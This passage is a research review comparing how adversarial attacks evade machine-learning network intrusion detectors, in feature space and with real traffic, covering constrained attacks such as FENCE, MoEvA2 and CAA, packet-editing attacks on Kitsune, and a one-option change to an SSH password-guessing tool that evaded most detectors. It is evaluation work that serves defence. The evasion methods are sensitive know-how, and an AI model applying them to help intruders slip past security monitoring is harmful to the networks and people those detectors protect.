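The number of features may not explain the difference, even though fewer features leave an attacker fewer options. The 2021 study cut NSL-KDD to 11 features because the time needed to learn rules grows exponentially with the number of features, and the detector's accuracy fell from 77% to 70%. But in the 2020 experiment with frozen features, the attacker's success began to decline only when it could change no more than about 12. The comparison is imperfect because the detector in that experiment still read all 41 features. Sheatsley and colleagues nonetheless argue in the journal version that reducing the number of features may be ineffective as a defence, because the weakness is not confined to a few of them.

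Which features remained in the 2021 detector probably matters more than how many. Its 11 features do not include the protocol, the service or the number of access-file operations, so the 2020 protocol rules cannot be expressed with them, and the attacker cannot make the two changes that the 2020 attack made most often. Neither study ran the 2020 attack on the 2021 detector, so it is unclear how much this hindered the attacker.

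Another difference is that the 2020 rules connect each feature only to the protocol, while the 2021 rules can connect any feature to any other. The 2020 rules would let the attack record several file operations in a flood of half-open TCP connections, which carry no data, because TCP permits both the connection status and the file count. In early experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the 2021 rules at every step of the attack instead of repairing the result, and found that in some cases the attack could reach only small, separate regions ("archipelagos") around the original record. They give no success rates for this version, but the finding suggests that the learned rules were a real obstacle in places, even though they were the loosest the method could produce.

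The evidence about the choice of attack is better, because the 2021 study tried two attacks against the same detectors and rules. Switching from PGD to the saliency attack cut the share of invalid examples at ten iterations from nearly 60% to 10% or less, and removed almost all the failed repairs. The successful 2020 attack is closely related to this saliency attack. So despite their opposite conclusions, the studies agree that an attack that changes few features can usually stay within the rules or return to them.

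The studies also measured evasion differently. The 2020 attack applies the rules as it runs, while the 2021 PGD test applies projection afterwards. Projecting afterwards tends to give lower evasion rates, so some disagreement would be likely even if the constraints were equally strict in both studies.

### How unrepaired examples raise the accuracy

Sheatsley and colleagues counted unrepaired examples as correctly classified, so a detector could appear more robust the longer the attack ran. They report that long PGD runs on NSL-KDD produced more of these examples, which raised the detector's accuracy. A real attacker would stop earlier or use another attack.

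For phishing, it is possible to estimate how much the counting mattered. Ben-Tov and colleagues set the 2021 results beside new tests with the same ten features and the same kind of rules:

| Attack on a phishing detector, after projection | Valid | Valid and misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as the 2021 study reported it | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Saliency attack, as the 2021 study reported it | 100% | 60.0% |
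| The 2021 PGD, rebuilt by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| PGD with better settings | 100% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 100% | 87.6% |

In the first row, every example that the solver repaired fooled the detector. The 40% counted as correct detections would then all be examples that the solver failed to repair. Leaving them out of the total raises the attack's success rate from 60% to 100%. The figures look rounded, so these rates may not be exact, but the counting rule clearly accounts for most of the apparent protection in this case.

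Failed repairs cannot account for all of the difference. The saliency attack had almost no failed repairs and still fooled the detector only 60% of the time. In the rebuilt version of PGD, 57% of the examples were valid and correctly classified, so either the repair had undone the evasion or the attack had failed before the repair. Sheatsley and colleagues likewise report that, after short PGD runs, the solver repaired most examples but the detector classified many of them correctly.

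The last two rows suggest that much of the remaining protection came from weak attacks. Better settings alone raised PGD's success rate from 32.4% to 67.1%, and CaFA, an attack designed for tables with mixed feature types, reached 87.6%. Ben-Tov and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the earlier claim that constraints markedly reduce attack success. The comparison with the first two rows is not exact, because they trained a larger neural network than the 2021 study, with five hidden layers instead of one, and used a different method to divide continuous values into ranges. However, the last three rows all come from their own experiments and differ widely.

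None of the percentages in the table is an evasion rate. The 2021 attacker wants the detector to make any mistake, so labelling a legitimate page as phishing counts as a success. On NSL-KDD, labelling a probe as a denial-of-service attack also counts, even though it would still alert the operator. The 2020 attacker succeeds only when the detector labels an attack as benign that it had not labelled benign before. A drop in accuracy in one study therefore can't be compared directly with a success rate in the other.

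The evidence supports a narrow version of the 2020 conclusion, that simple protocol rules did not stop a white-box attack on weak detectors. It also supports the 2021 finding that PGD mostly produces invalid vectors when it is run without those rules. The broader claim that constrained domains are inherently more robust has much weaker support. It depends on how well particular attacks still worked after a limited repair, and on counting failed repairs in the detector's favour.

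### What the altered records would mean as traffic

Both studies changed records and left the traffic alone. Nobody sent the altered attacks over a network to see whether they still worked.

The switch from UDP to TCP in the 2020 study may have removed the attack that a record described. UDP sends packets without setting up a connection, while TCP first requires an exchange between the two machines. An attack that exploits a flaw in a TFTP server can't be carried out by connecting to an FTP server, which is a different program. A flood of UDP packets could perhaps become a flood of TCP packets, but it would load the target differently and might fail where the original succeeded. The altered record is legal under the protocol lists in either case, and the detector might be correct to label it "benign" if the change has removed the attack.

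The 2021 class bounds reduce this problem but don't solve it, and they don't address features that describe more than one connection. Six of the 11 features in that study are rates, such as the share of recent connections to a host that ended in an error. To change such a rate, an attacker has to add or alter other connections. The detector will classify each of those connections too, which an attack on one vector at a time doesn't account for.

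Sheatsley and colleagues knew that the attacks needed checking, but in 2020 they gave several reasons for not doing so: whether an attack works depends on the network it targets, a modern copy of the NSL-KDD network would behave differently from the original, and a probe's success is hard to judge because it depends on whether the information is useful to the attacker. In 2021, they added that intrusion datasets do not always include the packets behind their records. These are fair reasons for not replaying old traffic, but the realizable evasion rate remains unknown.

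In the journal version, Sheatsley and colleagues add that building traffic by hand to match an adversarial record is "non-trivial (and intractable)", and suggest that attackers could use a commercial traffic generator instead. One such generator, IXIA PerfectStorm, was used to produce the attacks in the UNSW-NB15 dataset, and it accepts constraints on the traffic it generates. The suggestion is reasonable, but the researchers do not test it. Even if a generator matched the requested values, only an experiment with real packets could show whether the resulting traffic still harmed its target.

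## Do constraints still protect a detector when the attack is designed around them?

Constraints protect a detector only if valid evading vectors are rare. A standard attack may produce mostly invalid vectors even when valid evading ones are common.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines the attacker's task as finding the shortest change δ for which

y · f(x + δ) < 0 and g(x + δ) ≤ b.

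Here y is the correct class (+1 or −1), the sign of f is the detector's predicted class, and g and b express the constraints. PGD optimizes only for the condition on f, so it can return an invalid vector for every sample even when many vectors meet both that condition and the constraints.

### A step that breaks a constraint and one that keeps it

Suppose a detector of malicious web domains uses two features: the number of connections to a domain, c, and the average number per computer, a. Two computers contacted the domain, so a must equal c/2. The detector labels the domain malicious if the score 3 − 0.1c − 0.2a is above zero. With 10 connections, the average is 5 and the score is 1.

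An attack that ignores the relation between the features might raise both by 4, to c = 14 connections and an average of a = 9 per computer. The score falls to −0.2, which is benign, but 14 connections across two computers average 7, not 9. Projecting the vector by keeping c and recalculating a as 7 raises the score back to 0.2, and the detector catches the attack.

A joint step raises c and recalculates a each time. Each extra connection then lowers the score by 0.1 directly and by another 0.1 through the average. At c = 16 and a = 8, the score is −0.2 and the vector is valid. Its distance from the original is 6.7, compared with 5.7 for the invalid vector, and a budget of 7 allows both. A study that discarded or projected the invalid vector would have recorded a failed attack on a sample that can evade the detector.

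### FENCE

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, built an attack on neural networks from joint steps like this. They group features that depend on each other into families and choose one feature in each family as its representative. The attack repeats the following steps until the network labels the vector benign or the iterations run out:

1. Calculate the gradient for every feature the attacker can change, and pick the feature with the largest one.
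2. If that feature has no dependencies, change it alone.
3. If it belongs to a family, move the representative along its gradient and recalculate the rest of the family.
4. If the vector is now outside the budget, reduce the change until it fits.

The vector satisfies the stated constraints throughout the attack, so it needs no repair at the end. Dyrmishi and colleagues count FENCE among the attacks that handle the most kinds of constraints.

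One test used recordings of the Neris botnet from CTU-13. The detector's 756 features summarize the traffic on each port over one minute. The attack may add connections but not remove any, and it must update the port's totals, minimums and maximums to match while keeping packets within 1,500 bytes. Before the attack, the detector caught 397 of 407 malicious samples. The attack reached a 99% success rate, and with a budget above 10, it never needed more than 12 extra connections.

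The second test is more informative about constraints because Chernikova and Oprea ran constrained and unconstrained attacks on the same 412 detected samples. The detector used 89 features from a company's web logs to identify malicious domains. The unconstrained attack was Carlini and Wagner's gradient method from image recognition.

| Attack on the domain detector, budget 20 | Success rate |
|---|---|
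| Carlini–Wagner, ignoring constraints | 98% |
| Carlini–Wagner, then projection | 0.5% (2 of 412) |
| FENCE | 98.3% |
| Random choice of feature | 91.7% |
| Random choice of feature and step size | 57% |

The Carlini–Wagner vectors were invalid. In one, a single computer made 233.56 connections to the domain, but the average per computer was 59.94. FENCE shows that the constraints provided essentially no protection at this budget, although they appeared to cut the attack's success by 97.5 points when judged by projection.

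The two random baselines appear to keep FENCE's family updates. If so, valid evading vectors were so common that an attack choosing features at random could find them for most samples. The random baselines did poorly on the botnet features, so the gradient was important to the attack's success there.

These are white-box results against a fairly weak detector. When Chernikova and Oprea tried the vectors on other models trained on balanced data, 51.7% evaded a random forest and 40% evaded a logistic regression.

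### Turning constraints into penalties

FENCE needs someone to program the families and update rules for each new detector. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues replaced this work with a small language for writing constraints:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ≽ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

A constraint ω can be a comparison of two expressions, a list of values that a feature f may take, or two constraints joined by "and" or "or". An expression ψ can be a constant, a feature, a feature's original value xᵢ, or a sum, difference, product or quotient of other expressions. Because expressions can include original values, a constraint can require, for example, that the number of connections not fall below its original value.

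Each constraint then becomes a penalty that is zero when the vector satisfies the constraint and otherwise grows with the violation. The penalty for ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ is max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂), and for ψ₁ = ψ₂ it is |ψ₁ − ψ₂|. Joining two constraints with "and" adds their penalties, and joining them with "or" takes the smaller one. The invalid vector in the earlier example, with an average of 9 instead of 7, has a penalty of 2.

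Simonetto and colleagues built two attacks on these penalties. C-PGD is a gradient attack that maximizes

classifier error − sum of penalties.

Each step is therefore a compromise between fooling the detector and staying valid. On the botnet data, which has 360 constraints, C-PGD found no valid evading vectors. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the many penalty terms, whose gradients can point in conflicting directions. FENCE also follows gradients and succeeded on features from the same dataset, so C-PGD's failure is more likely due to how it combines the constraints than to its use of gradients. The comparison is loose because the networks and budgets differed.

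The other attack, MoEvA2, is the evolutionary search described earlier. Unlike C-PGD, it keeps classifier error and total penalty as separate objectives. It needs the detector's score but no gradient, so it also works on random forests. However, it needs about 10,000 queries per sample with the settings that Simonetto and colleagues used in 2024 (100 candidates in each of 100 iterations). Few real attackers could query a detector that often without being noticed.

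The 2024 Constrained Adaptive Attack combines both approaches. It first runs CAPGD, an improved gradient attack, and then uses the slower evolutionary search on the samples where CAPGD failed. CAPGD adapts its step size, tries a random starting point as well as the original sample, and after each step recalculates any feature that an equation determines. On phishing URLs, removing this recalculation made almost no difference, but removing the adaptive step size cut the evasion rate against one network from 88% to 63%. So on this dataset, much of the improvement came from better optimization rather than better handling of constraints.

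### How much of the drop remains

The 2021 experiments ran a standard attack and a constraint-aware one on the same detectors, so the two can be compared. The standard attack was PGD for the neural network and, for the forests, an older attack adapted from work by Papernot and co-authors.

| Detector (2021) | Standard attack, all vectors | Standard attack, valid only | MoEvA2, all vectors | MoEvA2, valid only |
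|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, neural network | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, random forest | 13.0% | 0% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Malware, random forest | 52.0% | 0% | 100% | 39.3% |
| Phishing URLs, random forest | 11.3% | 8.5% | 32.1% | 31.9% |

For the botnet network, the drop from 100% to zero came entirely from poor search, since MoEvA2 succeeded on every sample after 1,000 generations. Its success rate was 12.9% after 100 generations and 99.5% after 500. For phishing URLs, the constraints lowered MoEvA2's success rate by only 0.2 points. The botnet forest resisted both attacks even when invalid vectors counted as successes, so most of its robustness had little to do with constraints.

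Malware is the one case where constraints may have protected the detector substantially. For every file, MoEvA2 found a vector that evaded the detector and a vector that satisfied the constraints, but it found a single vector that did both for only 39.3% of files. The 61-point gap probably overstates the protection, because the malware search ran for only 100 generations, and the botnet search had barely started to succeed by that point.

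The distance limit may also explain part of the difference, because Simonetto and colleagues count a vector as valid only if it is within that limit. For malware the limit was 0.2, on features scaled from 0 to 1. Changing one binary feature, such as whether a program imports a particular Windows function, moves the vector by 1. The limit therefore ruled out every such change, even those a malware author could easily make.

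*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) repeated the comparison on five neural network designs for tabular data, counting invalid vectors as failed attacks. The table below converts its detection rates into evasion rates and adds the results of a longer search (1,000 iterations instead of 100) from the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) paper.

| Network (2024) | Botnet: standard | Botnet: CAA | Botnet: longer CAA | URL: standard | URL: CAA | URL: longer CAA |
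|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 90% | 96% |
| RLN | 0% | 4% | 100% | 5% | 89% | 90% |
| VIME | 0% | 57% | 100% | 42% | 46% | 69% |
| STG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 38% | 53% |
| TabNet | 0% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 88% | 100% |

Here, ignoring the constraints makes detectors look safer than they are and changes which one looks best. On phishing URLs, RLN seems the most robust of the five networks against the standard attack, and STG is in the middle. Against CAA, STG is the most robust and RLN is nearly the worst, so a security team that relied on the standard attack would choose the wrong network.

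The best evidence of real protection on botnet data comes from TabTransformer and STG, which withstood even the longer search. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the distance limit to ten times its usual value, STG still missed none of the samples it had caught, and TabTransformer missed only about 9%. But these results don't show whether the constraints were responsible, because there is no attack success rate for the same networks with invalid vectors included.

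One possible explanation is that both networks rely on features the attacker can't change, which are 324 of the 756. The two networks have identical precision and recall on the botnet data, so they may well depend on the same few features. In that case, the protection would come from the limits on which features the attacker can change rather than from the relations between features.

CAA also rarely succeeded on malware, evading each of the five networks on at most about 2% of samples. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust. But the distance limit was 0.5, so if the features were again scaled from 0 to 1, the attack could not change any binary feature here either. The low evasion rate is weak evidence that malware detectors resist attackers who can add as many imports as they like.

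### Newer attacks

In 2025 the Constrained Adaptive Attack was still a standard choice. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used it and CAPGD because they subsumed the other attacks then available. The study rejected CaFA, the strongest attack on phishing pages in the previous section, because its method of learning constraints can't handle datasets with very many constraints.

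CaFA narrowed the gap on phishing. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), CaFA still changes the vector before projecting it, but it changes each feature in a way that suits its type. Projection therefore does not always fail as badly as it did for the domain detector.

The number of adversarial examples an attack produces also depends heavily on its search method. In results from November 2026, Silva and colleagues gave two black-box image attacks the same kind of repair step and ran them on the same intrusion detector. HopSkipJump produced about four times as many adversarial examples as Boundary Attack, which tends to stay closer to the original sample.

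The diffusion method in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* is harder to apply here because the paper compares it with C-PGD and CAPGD only on credit-scoring data and reports how far vectors violate the constraints on average, not how many are fully valid. The 2025 and 2026 results thus support a smaller gap for phishing, but they don't overturn the finding that the two botnet networks resisted attack.

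### What written constraints leave out

Most studies specify only some kinds of constraint. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered which features an attacker can change. Only 13 also covered the values each feature can take and the relations between features. Even a study that covers all three kinds can miss individual rules.

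FENCE's botnet attack comes closer to a real object than most because it produces log records that match its feature vector. One added record describes 87 packets and 112,404 bytes, which is a plausible 1,292 bytes per packet. Chernikova and Oprea argue that the botnet keeps working because the attack only adds connections, but they did not send the traffic.

Chernikova and Oprea had only the features for the domain detector, so they had no web traffic to rebuild. One of their valid vectors raises a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years or obtain an older domain. They acknowledge the difficulty and suggest keeping this feature fixed if changing it is too hard.

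The phishing dataset of Simonetto and colleagues has a similar problem. Some of its features, such as the page's rank and whether Google has indexed it, come from outside services. The 14 constraints include sensible rules, for instance that a hostname can't be longer than the whole address, but the description of the dataset doesn't mention any features that a phisher can't change.

The malware constraints are 88 unchangeable features and seven relations among 24,222 features. One requires the total number of imported functions to be consistent with the individual imports. A feature vector can satisfy all seven relations without corresponding to any program that runs.

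## What happens in intrusion detection when the attacker must send real traffic?

Most evasion studies of intrusion detectors alter feature vectors. Some edit recordings of packets, and very few send new attack traffic through a network. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, searched 316 papers and examined the 201 that seemed to test evasion attacks. Only 12 of those collected their own data from a real network. Even fewer studies measure both feature-space and packet evasion on the same detector, so most of the figures below are packet evasion rates without a feature-space rate for comparison.

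### What a sender controls

An attacker who has taken over a computer controls when it sends each packet, how much padding the packet carries and whether to send extra ones. The victim controls the replies, and the network may delay or lose packets, which the sender's computer then retransmits. The sensor monitoring the traffic calculates the flow's totals and averages from the packets that pass it in both directions.

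*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with flow duration. A feature-space attack raises the duration value directly, but a real attacker has to make the malware wait between packets, which changes other features too.

In an invented example, a connection lasts two seconds, during which the attacker sends ten packets of 100 bytes and the server replies with eight packets totalling 4,000 bytes. The attacker then inserts five extra packets of 60 bytes without lengthening the connection.

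| Feature | Original | Server ignores the extra packets | Server answers each with 60 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Bytes sent | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Mean size of a sent packet | 100 | 87 | 87 |
| Mean gap between sent packets | 0.22 s | 0.14 s | 0.14 s |
| Packets received | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Bytes received | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,300 |
| Packets per second, both directions | 9 | 11.5 | 14 |
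| Bytes per second, both directions | 2,500 | 2,650 | 2,800 |

A feature-space attack could change only the first row. An attacker who sends real traffic changes six of the eight features, even if the server does not respond. A careful constrained attack could calculate the third column correctly from the second. The last column also depends on the server's behavior, which cannot be determined from rules about valid vectors.

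elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Problem-Space Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, turn this difference into a defence. They score each flow feature by how easily an attacker could change it through real traffic, so that a defender can choose features that are hard to change.

Attackers also rarely learn whether they have succeeded because, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, an intrusion detector sends its alerts to the security staff. An attacker may be able to infer the detector's decisions if the system automatically blocks what it detects, or may buy a copy of a commercial detector and experiment on it. Otherwise, an attack that requires learning thousands of the detector's decisions is unrealistic, even if every packet it sends is valid.

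### Checking vectors without sending traffic

Researchers can rule out some impossible flows by inspecting their feature vectors. *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) uses four tests: whether each value is in its permitted range, whether yes-or-no features are exactly 0 or 1, whether the flow belongs to only one category of each kind, and whether related features agree. A flow marked as both TCP and UDP fails the third test, and one whose byte count is too small for its packet count fails the fourth.

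As with other written constraints, a flow can pass these tests and still be unrealizable. The same thesis measures how well detectors trained by trial and error withstand the fast gradient sign method. With ε at 0.1, detectors using one learning algorithm missed an average of 27% of attacks on the UNSW-NB15 dataset, while those using three others missed between 77% and 90%. These miss rates were measured in feature space, and there is no traffic experiment to compare them with.

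The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* already objected in 2020 that an earlier attack on NSL-KDD produced feature vectors without any explanation of how to create malicious traffic that matches them.

### Evasion in edited recordings

Recorded network traffic contains the packets themselves, so researchers can edit the packets and have the detector extract the features again. Apruzzese and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, describe two such attacks from 2019. Aiken and Scott-Hayward changed packet contents in the IDS2017 dataset, assuming an attacker who knew some of the features and could not query the detector. Detection fell from 99.9% to 70%, an evasion rate of about 30%. Wu and co-authors trained a program to add redundant data to botnet packets from CTU-13. The modified packets evaded the detector in almost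 80% of cases, but the attack needed dozens of queries. Neither result comes with a feature-space evasion rate for the same detector to compare it with.

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that can delay the original packets and insert new ones that the victim should ignore, but can't delete packets or change their order. The attack first finds a feature vector that a substitute detector classifies as benign. Then it searches for delays and extra packets that bring the traffic's feature vector as close to that target as possible. In the main tests, it could add one packet for every two originals and make the traffic last up to five times as long.

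The main target was Kitsune, a 2018 detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags packets that differ from it. The attacker never sees Kitsune's output. The rates below are shares of the malicious packets that Kitsune flagged before the attack. The first three kinds of traffic come from Kitsune's own dataset and the others from CIC-IDS2017.

| Traffic | Evasion, attacker knows all features | Evasion, attacker knows none |
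|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Denial of service | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9% | 33.1% |

Editing packets can work very well, and knowing the features helps a lot in some cases. But these rates are per packet, and an operator needs to know whether an attack is happening at all. Kitsune originally detected about 92% of the 8,079 botnet packets, or roughly 7,400. At an evasion rate of 99.4%, it still detects about 40 of them. If one flagged packet is enough to raise an alert, the operator still finds out about the botnet.

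Even within one study, the evasion rate for real traffic also depends on the features the classifier uses. When Han and colleagues switched Kitsune's classifier from features of single packets to features of whole flows, evasion on the botnet traffic fell from 99.4% to 38.9%. For a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, the same switch raised evasion from 40.3% to 84.6%.

A weak search can make evasion rates too low on real traffic, just as it can in feature space. An older white-box attack that makes similar changes to packets evaded one detector, an isolation forest, on only 0.5% of the botnet traffic, while the new attack reached 33.6% with less knowledge. Testing only the older attack would have made the detector look nearly immune.

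To check that the edited attacks still worked, Han and colleagues replayed them in a network of virtual machines. The botnet, for example, still found the same eight vulnerable devices. The denial-of-service attacks still ran, but the added delays reduced the traffic they sent per second. Because an edited attack could last up to five times as long as the original, a flood could drop to a fifth of its original rate and still count as functional, even though that rate might be too low to overwhelm some servers.

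Han and colleagues don't report the feature-space rate, which is how often the target vectors themselves would have fooled Kitsune, so the size of the overstatement is unknown. They gave the detector the edited recordings and used the replay only to test whether the attacks worked. Verkerken and colleagues argue that researchers should instead replay the edited packets, record the traffic that reaches the router and give that recording to the detector, since packets may arrive late, out of order or twice.

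### New traffic from the attacker's computer

Verkerken and colleagues rerun the attack with a different command and record the traffic it produces, rather than editing anything. Their main example is a tool that guesses passwords for SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer. One option determines whether the tool makes several guesses per connection or only one. Changing it takes one character and no special privileges.

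They trained five kinds of detector on traffic from the setting with several guesses per connection, using corrected versions of two public datasets, CICIDS17 and CICIDS18. Since nobody can rerun the attacks on the original networks, they generated traffic for the other setting in a simulator configured to resemble those networks. They then repeated the experiment with real machines on a home network of more than 35 devices, where they also reversed the two settings. The attacker expects the detector to have been trained on one setting, but has no access to the detector and makes no queries.

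Before the change, every detector caught at least 99% of the attack flows. The table gives the share they caught afterwards.

| Detector | CICIDS17, trained on this attack | CICIDS17, trained on all attacks | CICIDS18 | Home network | Home network, settings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 99% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
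| Support vector machine | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 49% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These evasion rates are very high for an attack that involves no optimization, and they depend heavily on the training data. On the home network, two of the detectors that missed much or all of the attack in one direction caught all of it in the other.

Changing the network conditions lowered detection much less. Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards realistic problem-space adversarial attacks against machine learning in network intrusion detection*, proposed an attack that delays packets through the network settings of the attacker's computer. According to Verkerken and colleagues, this requires administrator rights and slows the computer's harmless traffic to the same target. They tested a similar attack in the simulator, with 24 combinations of delay, loss,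 corruption and duplication. For nine of the ten detectors trained on the public datasets, detection fell from above 99.9% to between 73% and 99%.

The exception was the random forest trained on CICIDS18, which caught none of the simulated traffic, even with the original command and the mildest network conditions. Its 0% in the table above may therefore reflect the simulator rather than the changed option. The other detectors recognized most of the simulated traffic when the command stayed the same, so the simulator is unlikely to explain their failures.

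Switching to a different password-guessing tool had intermediate success. With one alternative, the support vector machines and neural networks still caught over 89% of the flows, while the other detectors caught less than 2.2%. Attacks that send real traffic therefore vary widely in strength, and the attacker who needed the most privileges did worst.

### A valid vector that gave the wrong answer

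Verkerken and colleagues also used the home-network experiment to check feature-space editing directly. A researcher might expect that allowing up to six guesses per connection instead of one would produce about six times as many packets. So they took real flows from the one-guess setting, multiplied their packets and bytes by six, and recalculated the dependent features so that the vectors satisfied the domain constraints. They also did the reverse, dividing by six.

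They then tested these vectors on detectors trained on the setting the vectors were supposed to imitate. These detectors had caught nearly all the real flows from that setting. The neural network and the support vector machine also caught the imitations, but the decision tree, random forest and gradient boosting model caught none of them.

A researcher who used the edited vectors to predict how often real traffic would evade those three detectors would have predicted 100%, when the actual rate was practically zero. The overstatement is about 100 percentage points for those three detectors and about zero for the other two.

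The recorded traffic explains the error. Moving from one guess per connection to several increased the attacker's packets by only 60% and the server's by 155%, while the connection lasted about five times as long. Both settings begin with the same exchange of greetings and encryption keys, so the extra guesses add packets without repeating that exchange. The edited vectors followed every rule the researchers had imposed, but they described traffic that the tool does not produce.

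This is the closest thing to a paired result for network traffic here, but it has limits. The factor of six was an educated guess, and someone who understood the protocol better could have guessed better. Verkerken and colleagues also tested the imitations only on detectors trained on the imitated setting, and they didn't test whether edited vectors would have predicted the successful evasions in the table above.

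Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, likewise applied a feature-space attack and a problem-space attack to traffic from the same testbed. They asked whether hardening against the feature-space attack protects against the problem-space attack, not how far feature-space results overstate the success of problem-space attacks.

### What the 2026 stress test can support

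Feature-space evaluation remains common. *CPAD* (Ntako Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2025) changed the most influential flow features and projected the results back onto a set of constraints. In September 2026, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* used a simpler version of this method to compare XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that takes each flow as a line of text.

The attack moves a malicious flow x towards μ, the average of the benign flows in the training data:

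x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ.

The attack leaves six of the 29 features fixed, including the protocol. At ε = 0.2, it moves each of the others a fifth of the way to the benign average. The projection rules out negative and fractional counts and keeps retransmitted bytes from exceeding the total.

The paper reports F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. The approximate evasion rates below, for the flow-record dataset NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, come from those scores and the paper's false-alarm rates. The evasion rates exclude attack flows that each model already missed at ε = 0 (about 0.1% for XGBoost and 0.4% for RoBERTa).

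| Strength ε | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 13% |

The figures are good evidence that XGBoost is more sensitive than RoBERTa to this change on this dataset. The test included 15,000 benign flows, and false alarms stayed below 1%, so RoBERTa didn't do well by calling everything an attack. However, the comparison uses one training run of RoBERTa, and only 8,350 of the 15,000 attack flows were distinct after the change.

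The figures can't show how often a real attacker would succeed. The attack can change almost every numerical feature, including those that depend on the victim's replies, and it can break relations that the projection doesn't enforce. For example, if an attack flow has 1,000 bytes, 1 second and 1,000 bytes per second, and the benign averages are 4,000 bytes, 10 seconds and 400 bytes per second, the midpoint has 2,500 bytes, 5.5 seconds and 700 bytes per second. No real flow could have those values, because 2,500 bytes in 5.5 seconds is about 455 bytes per second.

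The paper describes its results as an "upper bound on adversarial robustness" because an attacker may not be able to produce its modified flows in real traffic. The results seem to be a lower bound instead. If some of the changes are impossible, the detectors could be more robust to real attackers than they were in the paper's tests.

The classifiers could also be less robust than these results suggest, because the attack is weak. The evasion rate against XGBoost fell from 55% to 30% when the attack strength doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. An attacker who chose the best strength for each flow would do at least as well as one who used the best single strength for all of them, and an attacker who aimed at a nearby benign flow instead of the overall average might do better. The results are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on real evasion.

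### Are these detectors unusually fragile?

Feature-space and real-traffic evasion rates may both be poor guides to how easily a well-trained detector can be evaded. Researchers train most of the detectors in these studies on a few public datasets, where simple quirks in how the data was collected can separate attacks from benign traffic. A detector that has learned such a quirk may fail as soon as anything changes.

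The *Three-Axis Stress Test* gives an example from the UNSW-NB15 dataset, in which different machines generated the benign and the malicious traffic. Every internet packet carries a time-to-live number, which the sending computer sets and each router along the way reduces by one. A detector can use this number to infer which machine sent a packet, and so score almost perfectly without learning anything about attacks.

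Removing the time-to-live shortcut was not enough. XGBoost still had an F1 score of 0.997 on the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.05 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contains traffic from another network. When the researchers also removed seven other suspicious features, the score on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 rose to 0.81 while the score on the original dataset barely changed, so a test on the original dataset could not have revealed the problem.

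In the opposite direction, even with the reduced set of features, XGBoost trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 caught only 3.9% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15, none of which had been altered. This is partly because the two datasets contain mostly different kinds of attack. Still, an attacker has little need for adversarial examples against a detector that misses so many ordinary attacks.

Verkerken and colleagues got similar results on CICIDS17. When their gradient boosting model had trained only on the password-guessing attack, it caught 99% of the flows with the changed option, a small variation of the attack in its training data. After training on all the attacks in the dataset, it caught almost none of these flows.

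The age of the data explains only part of this. Many early studies used KDD99, the 1999 dataset behind NSL-KDD, and Apruzzese and colleagues were already calling KDD99 outdated in 2021. But the detectors on the home network learned from newly recorded traffic and failed in much the same way. Their training data covered only one setting of one tool, so its narrowness is a more likely cause than age. A detector trained on both settings would probably catch both, though it might still miss the next variation.

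In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) applied two popular feature-space attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suggest that the misclassifications may occur because the changes distort the traffic classes themselves, so that the altered denial-of-service traffic is no longer an attack. The switch from UDP to TCP in the 2020 NSL-KDD study raised the same doubt.

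Distorted classes inflate only the feature-space rate, so they increase the overstatement. Fragile detectors can increase or reduce it. If a detector relies on an incidental feature that the sender can change, such as how many guesses share a connection, both rates may approach 100% and the overstatement nearly disappears. If it relies on something in the victim's replies, a feature-space attack may succeed every time while a real attack fails. A small overstatement on a benchmark can therefore mean either that the feature-space attack was realistic or that the detector was easy to fool by any method.

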